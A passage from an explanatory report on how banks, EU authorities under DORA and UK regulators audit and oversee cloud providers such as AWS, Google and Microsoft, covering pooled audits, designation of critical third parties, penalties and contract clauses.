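Girg and Bahnemann assume the split between 80 and 20 for illustration rather than deriving it from measurements, and the result depends heavily on it. If the common part were 95 units, a joint audit for 50 banks would require only 345 units from the provider. If it were 50 units, the audit would require 2,550. A group can therefore reduce the burden more by agreeing on a common scope than by recruiting more members, although the audit might then not cover a bank's unusual needs.

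The calculation leaves out the work of coordinating the participants through agreements, waivers and meetings. It also compares the joint audit with 50 separate audits that would probably never happen, since many of the banks would not have audited a hyperscaler on their own, for the same reason that Deutsche Börse did not. For the provider, the realistic alternative to 1,080 units may be a handful of separate audits, which could cost less than the joint one. Pooling makes each bank's audit cheaper but may also lead to more auditing in total, which is an advantage from a supervisor's point of view.

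There is some evidence that pooling audits produces savings. Chartered IIA's *10 April Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum*, a note from the British institute of internal auditors, reports that a pilot pooled audit of Google covered its intended scope and saved significantly compared with separate audits, but it gives no figures.

### Later audits of AWS and Google

Tuffers said the group audits all three hyperscalers every year. The public accounts are mostly about AWS and show that the format has changed from one audit to the next.

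| Audit | Institutions | Framework | How the auditors worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | 39 in the group | Not stated | Entirely remote, about six months |
| AWS, 2022 | More than 50 in the group | Cloud Controls Matrix | Remote and on site in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt, February to December |
| AWS, 2023 | More than 50 in the group | Cloud Controls Matrix | Remote and on site in Arlington, Virginia |
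| AWS, 2024 | Number not stated | Cloud Controls Matrix | On site at two locations, in Europe and North America, February to December |
| AWS, German insurers' first audit, announced August 2024 | 35 participants | C5 | Remote, through one external auditor |
| AWS, German insurers' second audit, announced March 2026 | 36 participants | C5 | Remote, through one external auditor |

The table gives the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group's total membership. Fewer institutions may have sent auditors to a particular audit, since members can choose which audits to join.

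The pandemic forced the group to audit Google remotely. Google shared its evidence through its own file-storage service and arranged the interviews by video, according to *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021), a post by Google Cloud's head of enterprise trust. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said that Google was very open about its processes and live systems. The auditors checked documents, reviewed samples and interviewed experts, which was enough "to reasonably satisfy" the participants' risk assessments. A remote audit can cover policies, records and software settings well, but it is weaker on the building itself because the auditors see only what someone points the camera at.

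The 2023 audit of AWS was the group's fifth. It covered selected services, including AWS's main computing service, and the regions where the institutions ran their systems, such as Frankfurt. AWS first taught the auditors about its technology, with online material and sessions in Paris, Barcelona and London. The auditors needed to understand the systems to test them, but this training also let AWS shape how they saw its technology. The on-site work took place at Amazon's second headquarters in Arlington, an office complex where auditors can meet engineers and look at records.

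In 2024 all the fieldwork was on site, at two locations. AWS does not say whether these were offices or data centres. The auditors assessed, among other things, how AWS protects the confidentiality of customer data, controls staff with special privileges, detects and investigates incidents, and manages employees from hiring to departure. The group's audits are therefore broader than the financial rules' emphasis on outages might suggest, and these subjects also matter for preventing the theft of model weights.

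The auditors in 2023 examined samples, as auditors usually do, because a company this large has too many records to read. Sampling is likely to catch common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose AWS had wrongly approved 1% of its staff's requests for access. An auditor who examined 25 approvals at random would have only a 22% chance of finding any of the mistakes. If AWS had wrongly approved 10%, the chance would be 93%. A good result is therefore evidence that a control usually works, but it doesn't rule out a failure on an important occasion.

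### The insurers' audit

The members of the German Insurance Association (GDV) chose a design closer to the one CISPE had wanted. They hired a single outside auditor, the German security company Deutsche Cyber-Sicherheitsorganisation (DCSO), for both of their audits of AWS. The DCSO examined evidence through a secure portal, held detailed video sessions with AWS's experts and asked follow-up questions.

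A small insurer can take part in this kind of audit without its own cloud specialist. Insurers in a larger group can also share a report. In this way, the 35 participants in the first audit covered more than 70% of the German market by revenue, according to AWS. AWS says the second audit covered more than 63% of insurance premiums. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that participation fell.

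The participating insurers found the second audit efficient and useful, but said it took substantial effort to plan and coordinate. For the first time, two of their own representatives sat in on the interviews, which gave the insurers a better idea of the quality of the audit work. This partly makes up for hiring a single auditor, since the insurers would otherwise know the provider only through that auditor's report. Sending two observers costs far less than sending a team of the insurers' own auditors, though two observers can't learn as much.

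Pooled auditing has also spread beyond finance. The Ingelheim Kreis Initiative, a group of large pharmaceutical and life sciences companies, has completed a joint audit of AWS.

The insurers' second audit appears to be the latest one described publicly. AWS announced the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group's 2024 audit in July 2025, about seven months after it ended, and said the 2025 audit had already begun. A year later, the latest post about the group on the AWS security blog was still the one on the 2024 audit. Later audits may still have gone ahead as planned, since neither the group nor AWS is obliged to announce them.

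### What stays secret

Only the participating institutions and their regulators may see the results of these audits, according to AWS's account of the 2022 audit. The public does not know how many problems the auditors found, how serious they were, whether the provider fixed them or which questions it declined to answer. An AI developer that rents machines in the same data center as the banks can't read the reports either.

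The details should stay secret because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. But the group could publish the number of findings in each domain, or the share that the provider had fixed within a year, without showing an attacker where to look. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

Most public accounts of these audits come from the companies that the banks audited. AWS and Google write about them on their corporate blogs, partly to attract more regulated customers, and they choose which of the auditors' remarks to quote. Nearly all of these remarks are expressions of thanks, but some also point to difficulties. In 2022 the auditors thanked AWS's security assurance team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information" (AWS). This suggests that the team's colleagues were slow to hand over information, and that the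 auditors needed the team's help even though they had an audit right.

Accounts from auditors are rarer. IT Auditor's two-part article *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020) describes Dutch auditors' experience of pooled audits at two providers in 2018 and 2019. Tuffers said that the group "works really nicely", but his company founded it and relies on it to satisfy its supervisors.

ECIIA, which represents internal auditors, has been more critical. It told the ECB in July 2024 that necessary information from cloud providers was "not always forthcoming", even when contracts included audit rights. It called the lack of support for audits a general problem that no single bank's auditors could solve. The complaint was about cloud audits in general, and ECIIA supports pooled audits. It also asked whether the ECB would regulate cloud providers itself, because otherwise financial firms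 might not be able to get all the information they needed.

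## What can EU authorities demand from a cloud provider directly?

The EBA, EIOPA and ESMA, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, directly oversee technology suppliers under DORA. They can require documents, enter buildings and impose daily penalties on a provider that obstructs them, but they cannot order the provider to fix the problems they find.

### From the banks' registers to a list of 19

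The authorities first have to find out which suppliers the financial sector depends on. DORA's chapter on the *Managing of ICT third-party risk* therefore requires every financial entity to keep a register of all its ICT service contracts and mark those that support critical or important functions. Each entity reports on its contracts to its supervisor at least once a year, and the supervisor can ask for the full register. Together, the registers show how many banks would be harmed if a particular provider failed.

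The authorities then assess the providers against four criteria, which Article 31 of the official text on EUR-Lex sets out:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would affect financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets
- how important those customers are, especially how many are banks whose own failure would endanger the financial system
- how far the customers rely on the provider for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
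- how hard the provider would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving away would be slow, expensive or risky

The third criterion covers dependence that a bank may not have chosen. If a bank buys fraud-detection software from a company that runs it on AWS, the bank's reliance on AWS counts, even if the bank has no contract with AWS.

A provider that meets the criteria has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement before the authorities decide. Oversight must begin within a month of the decision, and the provider must tell its financial customers about its new status. Some providers are exempt, including those that serve only their own corporate group and those that operate in a single EU country for financial firms active only there.

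The authorities announced their first decisions on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) do quite different kinds of work:

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft |
| Other software and cloud companies | IBM, Oracle, SAP |
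| Data-centre operators | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Consulting and outsourcing | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

Equinix and InterXion rent out space where other companies install their own computers. Because both are on the list, the authorities can examine the owner of a building as well as the company whose computers are inside.

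A designated provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of the assets held by the provider's financial customers. The EBA became Lead Overseer for all 19 providers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), presumably because banks have much larger balance sheets than the providers' other financial customers. The three authorities run their oversight through one joint directorate, which makes the choice of Lead Overseer less important. Marc Andries has headed the directorate since October 2024, according to EBA's *ESAs appoint Director to lead their DORA joint oversight* (2024). Each provider has a joint examination team made up of directorate staff and specialists from the authorities that supervise the banks and other financial firms using the provider.

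### What the Lead Overseer may examine

The Lead Overseer has to judge whether the provider properly manages the risks that its technology creates for financial entities. Many of the subjects listed in Article 33 concern outages, such as recovery plans and the ease of moving data elsewhere, but the list also includes data confidentiality and the physical security of data centres. An examiner could therefore ask who may enter a server hall or read a customer's files, questions that would also interest an AI developer.

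However, the examiner would have to ask on behalf of financial entities. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) excludes issues with services that a provider sells to customers not covered by DORA, such as a typical AI developer. If the overseer made a provider tighten security in a building that banks and an AI developer both use, the developer would benefit incidentally, but it would have no right to request the examination or see the results.

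DORA gives the Lead Overseer several tools, which differ mainly in what a refusal costs the provider:

| Tool | What the Lead Overseer may do | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Ask for information and documents | No penalty, but any answer must be accurate |
| Formal decision requiring information | Set a deadline for contracts, policies, audit reports, incident reports and other documents | Daily penalty |
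| General investigation | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives, request records of telephone and data traffic | Daily penalty |
| Inspection in the EU | Enter any business premises, and seal rooms or records during the inspection | Daily penalty, and supervisors may make banks end their contracts |
| Inspection outside the EU | Enter premises, examine and copy records, interview people who agree to it | No inspection takes place |
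| Recommendation | Propose changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting | Possible public disclosure, and supervisors may restrict banks' use of the service |
| Follow-up report | Require an account of what the provider did about a recommendation | Daily penalty |

The overseer must give reasonable notice of an inspection, with the same exceptions that the EBA allowed banks in 2019. Like a bank, it may consider the provider's certificates and audit reports, but it does not have to accept them in place of its own work. Providers can challenge its formal decisions before the authorities' Board of Appeal and the Court of Justice of the European Union.

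### How large the penalty can be

If a provider obstructs an examination, the Lead Overseer must give it at least 30 days to comply and hear its side. If it still does not comply, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. The penalty runs until the provider complies or six months have passed.

For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, or about €274 million a day, the maximum penalty is €2.74 million a day. Over six months, that comes to roughly €499 million, or about half a percent of one year's turnover. The percentage is the same for a company of any size. A hyperscaler could afford that, but it would also have to explain to its regulated customers why it was keeping inspectors out. The overseer must publish each penalty unless publication would seriously harm the markets or do disproportionate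 damage to the companies involved.

DORA is less clear about whose turnover counts. The official list names European subsidiaries for Amazon (Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl), Google Cloud and Microsoft. DORA considers the whole corporate group when assessing how critical a provider is, but its article on penalties refers only to the turnover of the "critical ICT third-party service provider". If that meant the subsidiary alone, the maximum penalty could be much lower.

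### Inspections outside the EU

The hyperscalers rely on engineers and managers in the United States for much of their work for European banks. DORA allows the Lead Overseer to carry out inspections there only if it considers the visit necessary, the visit relates directly to services for EU financial entities, the foreign authority has been officially notified and has not objected, and the provider consents.

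The last condition is the weak point, because it lets the provider refuse to be inspected. Even with consent, the overseer can't seal rooms or summon the provider's representatives, as it can in the EU. If the visit can't go ahead, the overseer works from the facts and documents it has, records what it couldn't establish, and takes this into account in its recommendations. A refusal might lead to stricter recommendations.

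DORA makes up for some of this by requiring critical providers from outside the EU to have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of their designation. Financial entities may no longer use a provider that misses this deadline. The overseer can then require documents from the subsidiary, including documents about work done elsewhere. This is useful for checking policies and logs, but it is no substitute for watching an administrator in Seattle try to open a restricted system. In January 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even with some EU subsidiaries on the list.

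### When a provider rejects a recommendation

Suppose a joint examination team finishes an inspection on 31 March. It has found that some of a cloud provider's engineers can approve their own access to storage systems that hold banks' data. The Lead Overseer wants a second person to approve each request.

It has three months, until 30 June, to adopt the recommendation. In that time it must give the provider 30 days to show how the change would affect customers outside the financial sector. A hospital, for example, might wait longer for an urgent repair. An AI developer's interests could also come up, but only if the provider chose to raise them.

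If the provider receives the recommendation on 30 June, it has 60 days, until 29 August, to say it will comply or explain why it won't. It might answer that a second approval would slow emergency work. The Lead Overseer must publish the provider's name and the nature of the problem if it finds this explanation insufficient, unless publication would do disproportionate damage or could destabilise the markets.

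The banks' supervisors then inform them of the risk, and the banks have to take it into account. A bank could encrypt its data with keys that the provider's engineers can't reach, or negotiate a stricter access rule for its own systems. If a supervisor thinks a bank has done too little and warns it, the bank has 60 days to make suitable contractual arrangements. After that the supervisor may, as a last resort, order the bank to suspend its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the risk, or to end the contract.

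In this example, eight months pass between the end of the inspection and the first possible order, which is addressed to the bank. The daily penalty applies to obstructing an examination or withholding a follow-up report, not to rejecting a recommendation. A provider that gave inspectors full access, truthfully reported that it had changed nothing, and explained why would therefore owe no penalty.

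The remaining sanction, ordering a bank to leave its provider, is severe but hard to use. The authorities designate a provider for oversight partly because banks can't easily replace it. Before ordering a bank to leave, the supervisor must consider whether leaving would endanger the bank's operations, and it must give the bank time to adjust. A hyperscaler can reasonably doubt that a supervisor would order a large bank to move its payment system within a few months.

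The threat of a narrower order is more believable. The supervisor may suspend only part of a service, or its "use or deployment", which seems to allow an order that leaves a bank's existing systems running but stops it from moving new ones to the provider. If several large banks received such orders, the provider would lose future business, but nobody's payments would be interrupted. However, each bank's own supervisor decides whether to issue an order, and supervisors may disagree. The Lead Overseer can try to align them by issuing a non-binding, non-public opinion.

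The recommendations therefore work mainly because the provider wants to keep its financial customers, as do the banks' own audit rights. But the overseer acts for the whole sector, and it can recommend changes to a provider's standard terms where these might create a single point of failure. Individual banks have little hope of negotiating such changes. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, noted in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks were still behind in renegotiating their contracts. Tuominen also reported that cloud services rose from around 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, which gives a sense of how much business providers have at stake.

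The United States has a simpler and much older power. Under the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, a federal bank supervisor may regulate and examine certain services that a bank buys from another company, such as bookkeeping and data processing, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The supervisor does not have to designate the supplier as critical first, and the bank must report the arrangement within 30 days. Like DORA, the Act was not written to protect the provider's other customers. It applies to the service rather than the whole supplier, so it gives bank supervisors no general authority over a large cloud provider, and unlike DORA, it does not extend to insurers or securities firms.

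### Oversight in 2026

By the end of 2025, weeks after the designations, the authorities had opened formal contact with the 19 providers, set up the joint examination teams and drafted an oversight plan for 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. They also prepared to charge the providers fees from 2026, because DORA requires providers to pay for their own oversight. Tuominen described the system as fully operational since January 2026 and expected it to focus on subcontracting and on how providers deliver critical services, to prevent disruptions that could spread through the financial system.

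Nathaly Rey, Google Cloud's director of regulatory response, wrote in the same issue of the Eurofi magazine as Tuominen that the company would help the overseers understand how it works. Rey also pointed out that cloud providers operate differently from financial firms, and asked for the EU, UK and US systems to produce comparable results. The EU authorities signed a cooperation agreement with their UK counterparts in January 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

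It is less clear how far the examinations have progressed. Neither Tuominen in March nor Business Quarter in December mentions a completed inspection, a recommendation or a penalty, though there may have been some. DORA requires publication of penalties and of inadequate responses to recommendations, with exceptions, but a provider could receive a recommendation and follow it without the public hearing of it. An inspection finished in the autumn of 2026 might also not produce a recommendation until early 2027.

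The authorities must update the list every year. In early December 2026, Business Quarter still reported the original 19 names, none of them a specialist AI developer. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably meet the criteria in future. Andries said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

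An AI developer can apply for designation instead of waiting for the authorities to choose it. The application is open to any ICT provider that is not on the list and costs €50,000, and the authorities decide within six months, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*. They apply the usual criteria, so a developer has to show that the financial sector depends on it.

Designation would let the Lead Overseer examine the developer, but it would not give the developer any right to examine its own cloud provider. The Lead Overseer could ask the developer about the suppliers it relies on and make recommendations about its subcontracting, so the developer might have to explain how a hyperscaler protects the machines that run its models. However, the overseer would be concerned with the service that banks receive rather than with the model weights.

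## How does the UK oversee cloud providers as critical third parties?

The UK's financial regulators can order a cloud provider to change how it operates, which the EU's Lead Overseer cannot do, but they cannot fine the provider. Banks that use the provider receive more information about it but gain no new right to inspect it.

### From a warning to a working regime

According to HM Treasury, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the financial sector's reliance on outside suppliers in 2017, and turned to cloud providers in particular in 2018. The committee warned in 2021 about growing reliance on a few providers, and the government announced its plans in 2022. Parliament then passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added a chapter on critical third parties to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), the UK's main statute on financial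 regulation.

The chapter gives powers to three regulators: the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. Their joint guidance, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), explains what they expect of providers.

The regulators published draft rules in December 2023 and received 62 responses. Providers wanted the regulators to rely on existing certificates and tests, while financial firms wanted more information from the providers, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement that accompanied the final rules. The FCA published the same statement as PS24/16. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

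The UK's rules for critical third parties bind a provider only after the Treasury has designated it, and the Treasury designated none for more than 18 months. In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A parliamentary committee pressed for designations in January 2026, and the Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It announced the first four designations on 10 July.

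### Who decides

The Treasury decides whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much the supplier's services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many and what kinds of financial firms buy them. One respondent called "confidence" too subjective. The regulators kept the word in their own rules because they think a loss of confidence is the most likely way for a technical failure to become a financial crisis. For example, customers who can't reach their accounts may start to doubt that the bank has their money.

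The Treasury usually designates a supplier on the regulators' recommendation but does not need one. It must notify the supplier and consider any objections. It normally gives the supplier three months to object and expects to decide within about three months after that. Parliament neither debates nor approves the resulting regulations. Unlike in the EU, a supplier cannot apply for designation, because the Act has no procedure for this. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules will give the regulators more information about firms' suppliers and incidents, which should help them find further candidates.

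Once a designation takes effect, the three regulators oversee the provider together. Each can make its own rules, but all three have issued the same ones, so a provider can find all its duties in any one rulebook. Each regulator must consult the other two before using its powers.

### What a provider must do

Most of the rules apply only to a "systemic third party service", meaning one whose failure or disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the UK. These rules apply whichever country the provider runs the service from.

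The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) begins with six "fundamental rules". A provider must:

- conduct its business with integrity
- use due skill, care and diligence
- act prudently
- have effective strategies and systems for managing risk
- organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively
- deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators, and tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to know

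The first five fundamental rules cover only systemic services. The sixth covers everything the provider sells to UK financial firms, because the regulators could otherwise miss a problem in a service that nobody had yet classified as systemic. Two respondents opposed the fundamental rules, one because company law contains similar duties, but the regulators thought the regime would be much harder to enforce without the rules.

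Eight more specific requirements apply to systemic services:

| Requirement | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a contact for the regulators and give essential staff clear responsibilities |
| Risk management | Identify and manage risks to the service, and learn from incidents and tests |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from suppliers, and take reasonable steps to make essential suppliers cooperate |
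| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to make the technology resilient, and test its protections regularly |
| Changes | Assess, test and approve each change before making it |
| Mapping | Within 12 months, document the people, assets, technology and suppliers behind the service |
| Incidents | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and keep a plan for incidents, called a playbook |
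| Ending a service | Support an orderly end or transfer, and return the customers' data |

One respondent wanted to replace all eight with a statement that the provider followed ISO/IEC 27001 and a related standard. The regulators accept such standards as partial evidence. A certificate can confirm that a security control exists without showing that it works.

The provider sets its own maximum level of disruption, which must include a time limit, and tells its customers what it is. If the limit for a storage service is four hours and a bank's payments can survive only two hours without it, the bank knows it needs a backup. The regulators first wanted providers to take their customers' limits into account, but respondents objected that a provider often doesn't know what a bank uses its service for, and that limits vary between banks.

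At least once a year, the provider should test whether it can stay within its limit in "severe but plausible" conditions. It should regularly include a scenario in which essential data is deleted, manipulated or compromised, for example by a malicious insider. These tests assume that the damage has already happened, so they can measure how well a provider recovers after an insider corrupts a database, but not whether it would have stopped the insider from copying it.

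The provider must also rehearse its playbook with a representative sample of its financial customers, first within 12 months of designation and then at least every two years. Banks do not have to take part.

Finally, the provider must assess its own compliance. It must send the regulators an interim self-assessment within three months of designation, and an annual one to both the regulators and the customers of its systemic services. Under the guidance, these should be balanced and avoid "an excessive 'good news culture'". The four companies designated in July 2026 had to submit their interim self-assessments by 13 October. Banks won't receive the first annual ones until 2027.

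### Reporting incidents

A provider must tell the regulators and the affected financial firms about any incident that seriously disrupts a systemic service. It must also tell them about any incident affecting its own operations that seriously harms, or may seriously harm, the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of the firms' data.

Because of the words "or may", a provider must report a break-in that could cause serious harm even if it can't tell whether anything was stolen. Suppose an intruder reaches the network from which a provider's engineers manage its storage servers, and the possible harm is serious. The provider must report the incident as soon as practicable, without waiting to establish whether the intruder copied anything. It then sends an update after any significant change and a final report on the causes, normally within 30 working days of resolving the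 incident. A bank with data on those servers may therefore learn of the break-in early enough to replace its encryption keys. An AI developer with model weights on the same servers would have to rely on its contract for a warning, because the term "affected firm" covers only financial firms.

Providers also do not have to warn banks about security flaws they have not yet fixed. Four respondents feared that the draft rules would require such warnings, which could help attackers, and the regulators removed any such duty. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a bank might not hear of a known flaw until someone has exploited it.

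### How the regulators can intervene

The regulators can require information and documents from the provider and from other companies in its group. They can also call for a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert. Either the provider or the regulator appoints the expert, and the provider pays. If the provider appoints the expert, their contract must waive confidentiality towards the regulators and let them obtain working papers and any drafts the provider has seen. The regulators could therefore compare a draft with the final report to see whether the provider had pressed for milder wording.

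These reviews take place only when a regulator sees a reason for one. A respondent recommended regular reviews by independent parties, but the regulators chose not to require them.

Entering a cloud provider's premises is harder for UK regulators than for those in the EU, because the chapter on critical third parties contains no general power of inspection like the Lead Overseer's. A regulator that suspects a breach can appoint investigators and apply for a warrant to enter premises, but a British warrant has no force at a data centre in Virginia. The power of direction is very broad, so a regulator could perhaps direct the provider to let the regulator's staff in.

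Under that power, a regulator may order a designated provider to do, or stop doing, anything the order specifies, if it considers this necessary or expedient for its objectives. A UK regulator could therefore order the second approval for engineers' access that the Lead Overseer could only recommend, and the order could take effect immediately if necessary. The provider could challenge the order before a tribunal. If the order was meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, the provider would not be liable in damages for following it in good faith, even if another customer lost out as a result.

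A provider that disobeys an order or breaks the rules faces public censure, conditions on its services or a ban on serving financial firms. Parliament gave the regulators no power to impose fines. They may impose a ban only if it will not threaten financial stability. Since the Treasury designates companies whose disruption could threaten that stability, a complete ban on a hyperscaler would almost never be lawful. A ban on new contracts for a single service could be lawful, because the regulators can treat different services and customers differently.

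### The first nine companies

The four designations of July 2026 covered the largest cloud providers to UK finance. On 17 November the Treasury announced five more, most of which supply software, data or payment services made for financial firms. The FCA lists the first group, and Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, names the second:

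| Designated company | Main business | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud services | In effect from 13 July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud services | In effect from 13 July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud services and software | In effect from 13 July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud services and software | In effect from 13 July 2026 |
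| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software, besides managing funds | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Financial data and software | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Software and services for securities trading | Announced 17 November 2026 |
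| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | Announced 17 November 2026 |

Form3 runs its service on several providers' clouds at the same time, so the failure of one designated company could test another's precautions.

Designation differs from authorisation, the licence that a bank needs to operate. The Treasury told the parliamentary committee that designation implied no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a provider's services. A provider may state publicly that the Treasury has designated it, but must not suggest that the regulators endorse it or that designation makes its services better. Nine respondents doubted that this ban would stop designation from affecting competition, partly because banks might still see it as a mark of quality. The regulators replied that a bank must still justify its choice of supplier, and that compliance costs would offset some of the advantage.

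Oversight covers only the services a provider supplies to UK financial firms, so an AI developer that rents processors from one of these companies is outside the regime. The same is true in the EU.

### Information for customers, but no audit right

The UK regime gives a bank no right to enter a provider's premises, question its staff or choose what an examiner looks at. The bank still has to get those rights through its own contract, on the terms the PRA expects in SS2/21. In Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, the lawyer Angus McFadyen points out that firms will still need to negotiate their contracts in the normal way.

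A provider must give customers of its systemic services enough information to manage their risks, so a bank now has a right to information it previously had to bargain for. This includes the results of the provider's tests and exercises, its maximum level of disruption and its annual self-assessment. Under the guidance, providers should be transparent "by default", for example by summarising the main findings of a skilled person's review.

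How much a bank learns depends largely on the provider, which writes the self-assessment and may redact confidential or sensitive parts. The regulators first proposed that customers receive only a summary, but agreed to the full document, with redactions, after four respondents asked for it. The provider gives the regulators supporting evidence, such as audit reports, if they ask for it, but the rules do not entitle a bank to that evidence. A bank that doubts a redacted passage has to use its contractual audit right or raise the matter with its supervisor.

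The Act also excludes its usual right to sue for damages when a provider breaks the rules. If a provider sends a bank a misleading self-assessment, the regulators can act against the provider, but the bank can sue only on other legal grounds, such as breach of contract.

### Who pays for the oversight

The regulators recover their costs from the companies they regulate, but they have not yet decided how to charge critical third parties. According to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026), they opened a discussion on 24 November 2026 in the FCA's consultation paper CP26/41. They asked for views by 19 January 2027 on the principles for charging, the fee structure, the calculation method and the "tariff base" (the measure of size used to divide the cost).

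The regulators have also asked designated companies and likely candidates how much they earn from systemic services, which suggests that fees could be based on that income. This would cost smaller companies less than a flat fee. If a cloud provider earned £900 million from such services and a payment processor earned £100 million, the processor would pay a tenth of their combined bill under an income-based fee and half under a flat one. An income-based fee would also give providers a financial reason to argue that a service was not systemic.

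Providers pay the fees in addition to their compliance costs, and nine respondents to the 2023 consultation expected providers to pass their costs on to banks. The regulators estimated that the regime would bring the UK a net benefit of £5 million to £62 million a year. Twelve respondents thought the regulators had underestimated the costs, but none offered another figure.

### How the UK and EU regimes compare

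| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Designated companies, early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Can a provider apply? | Yes, for €50,000 | No |
| Changing a provider's practices | Recommendation | Binding order |
| Financial penalty | Daily, for obstructing the overseer | None |
| Entering premises | Inspection within the EU; elsewhere only with the provider's consent | Under a warrant |
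| Local presence | EU subsidiary | UK address for documents |
| Incidents | Banks report to their supervisors | Providers report to regulators and affected firms |
| Last resort | Supervisors make banks suspend or leave the service | Regulators restrict or ban the provider's services to financial firms |
| Fees | Providers pay | Method under discussion |

The EU authorities are better equipped than the UK regulators to find a problem, because they can inspect buildings and penalise a provider that withholds documents, but the UK regulators are better equipped to get it fixed. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are subject to both regimes. If confidentiality rules allowed, the EU authorities could share inspection findings under their cooperation agreement with the UK, and a UK regulator could base an order on them.

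## Have these powers made cloud services safer?

Most large European banks appear to have obtained audit rights over their cloud providers, and some use them regularly. It is much less clear whether this has made cloud services more secure, because a bank may never use its rights and an audit may not lead to any changes.

### Do banks get the clauses?

The best comparison comes from the *Treasury Cloud Report*, the U.S. Treasury's 2023 study of American financial firms. Some of the firms interviewed believed that audit rights were harder to get in the United States than elsewhere. They attributed this to foreign rules, pointing to the EBA's 2019 guidelines. This explanation is plausible because AWS, Microsoft and Google sell to banks on both sides of the Atlantic. However, it rests on interviewees' impressions, not a count of contracts.

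Some larger firms told the U.S. Treasury that they got better treatment than small ones on audit rights and access to information, but even the largest found negotiations difficult. One early customer's draft contract would have let the provider cut it off without notice, though the customer eventually negotiated a notice period. Firms also said that some of these problems went away as providers learned why supervisors wanted such terms.

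The United States responded by helping banks negotiate with cloud providers. In May 2023 the Treasury announced a steering group of officials and companies in *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023). Later work produced a shared dictionary of cloud terms, according to Moody's. It also produced *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024), a guide to cloud contracts from the FSSCC, the financial industry's coordinating council for security. These documents help a small bank know what to ask for, but the provider can still refuse.

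ECB Banking Supervision reported in February 2024 that more than 10% of banks' contracts for critical functions did not comply with the rules. *Outsourcing and its risks are a top priority* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the share at about 12% and notes that the banks reported it themselves, so the true share may differ. The figure covers all outsourcing, including services from companies in the bank's own group. If the other 88% met the EBA's guidelines, they must have contained an audit clause, because the guidelines required one in every contract for a critical function.

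DORA then added new requirements, and many contracts fell behind. In February 2025, the head of IT supervision at BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, said that some firms might not yet have adapted all their contracts. DORA had no grace period, but BaFin would accept a sensible timetable that dealt with the greatest risks first. A year later, *The First Year of DORA* (Schmeisser, 2026) reported that supervisors still found a large number of contracts without the new minimum terms, and that many had no exit plan. Fabasoft, which published the article, sells software for repairing such contracts, but Tuominen of the ECB also said in 2026 that some banks were behind. Many of the outdated contracts may still include the audit right that the older guidelines required.

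The clauses may also make the service more expensive. In IT Finanzmagazin's *Verhandeln mit Microsoft, SAP & Co* (2026), the negotiation consultant Alperen Can argues that compulsory terms leave a bank with less to trade for a lower price. A bank that insists on its own on-site audits may also lose potential suppliers, because not every provider can offer both these and pooled audits. Can gives no figures for the extra cost, but the argument makes sense, because a provider that knows a bank can't legally sign without a clause has little reason to include it for free. But the provider can't sell services for critical functions to any EU bank unless it accepts the clause.

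### Do banks use them?

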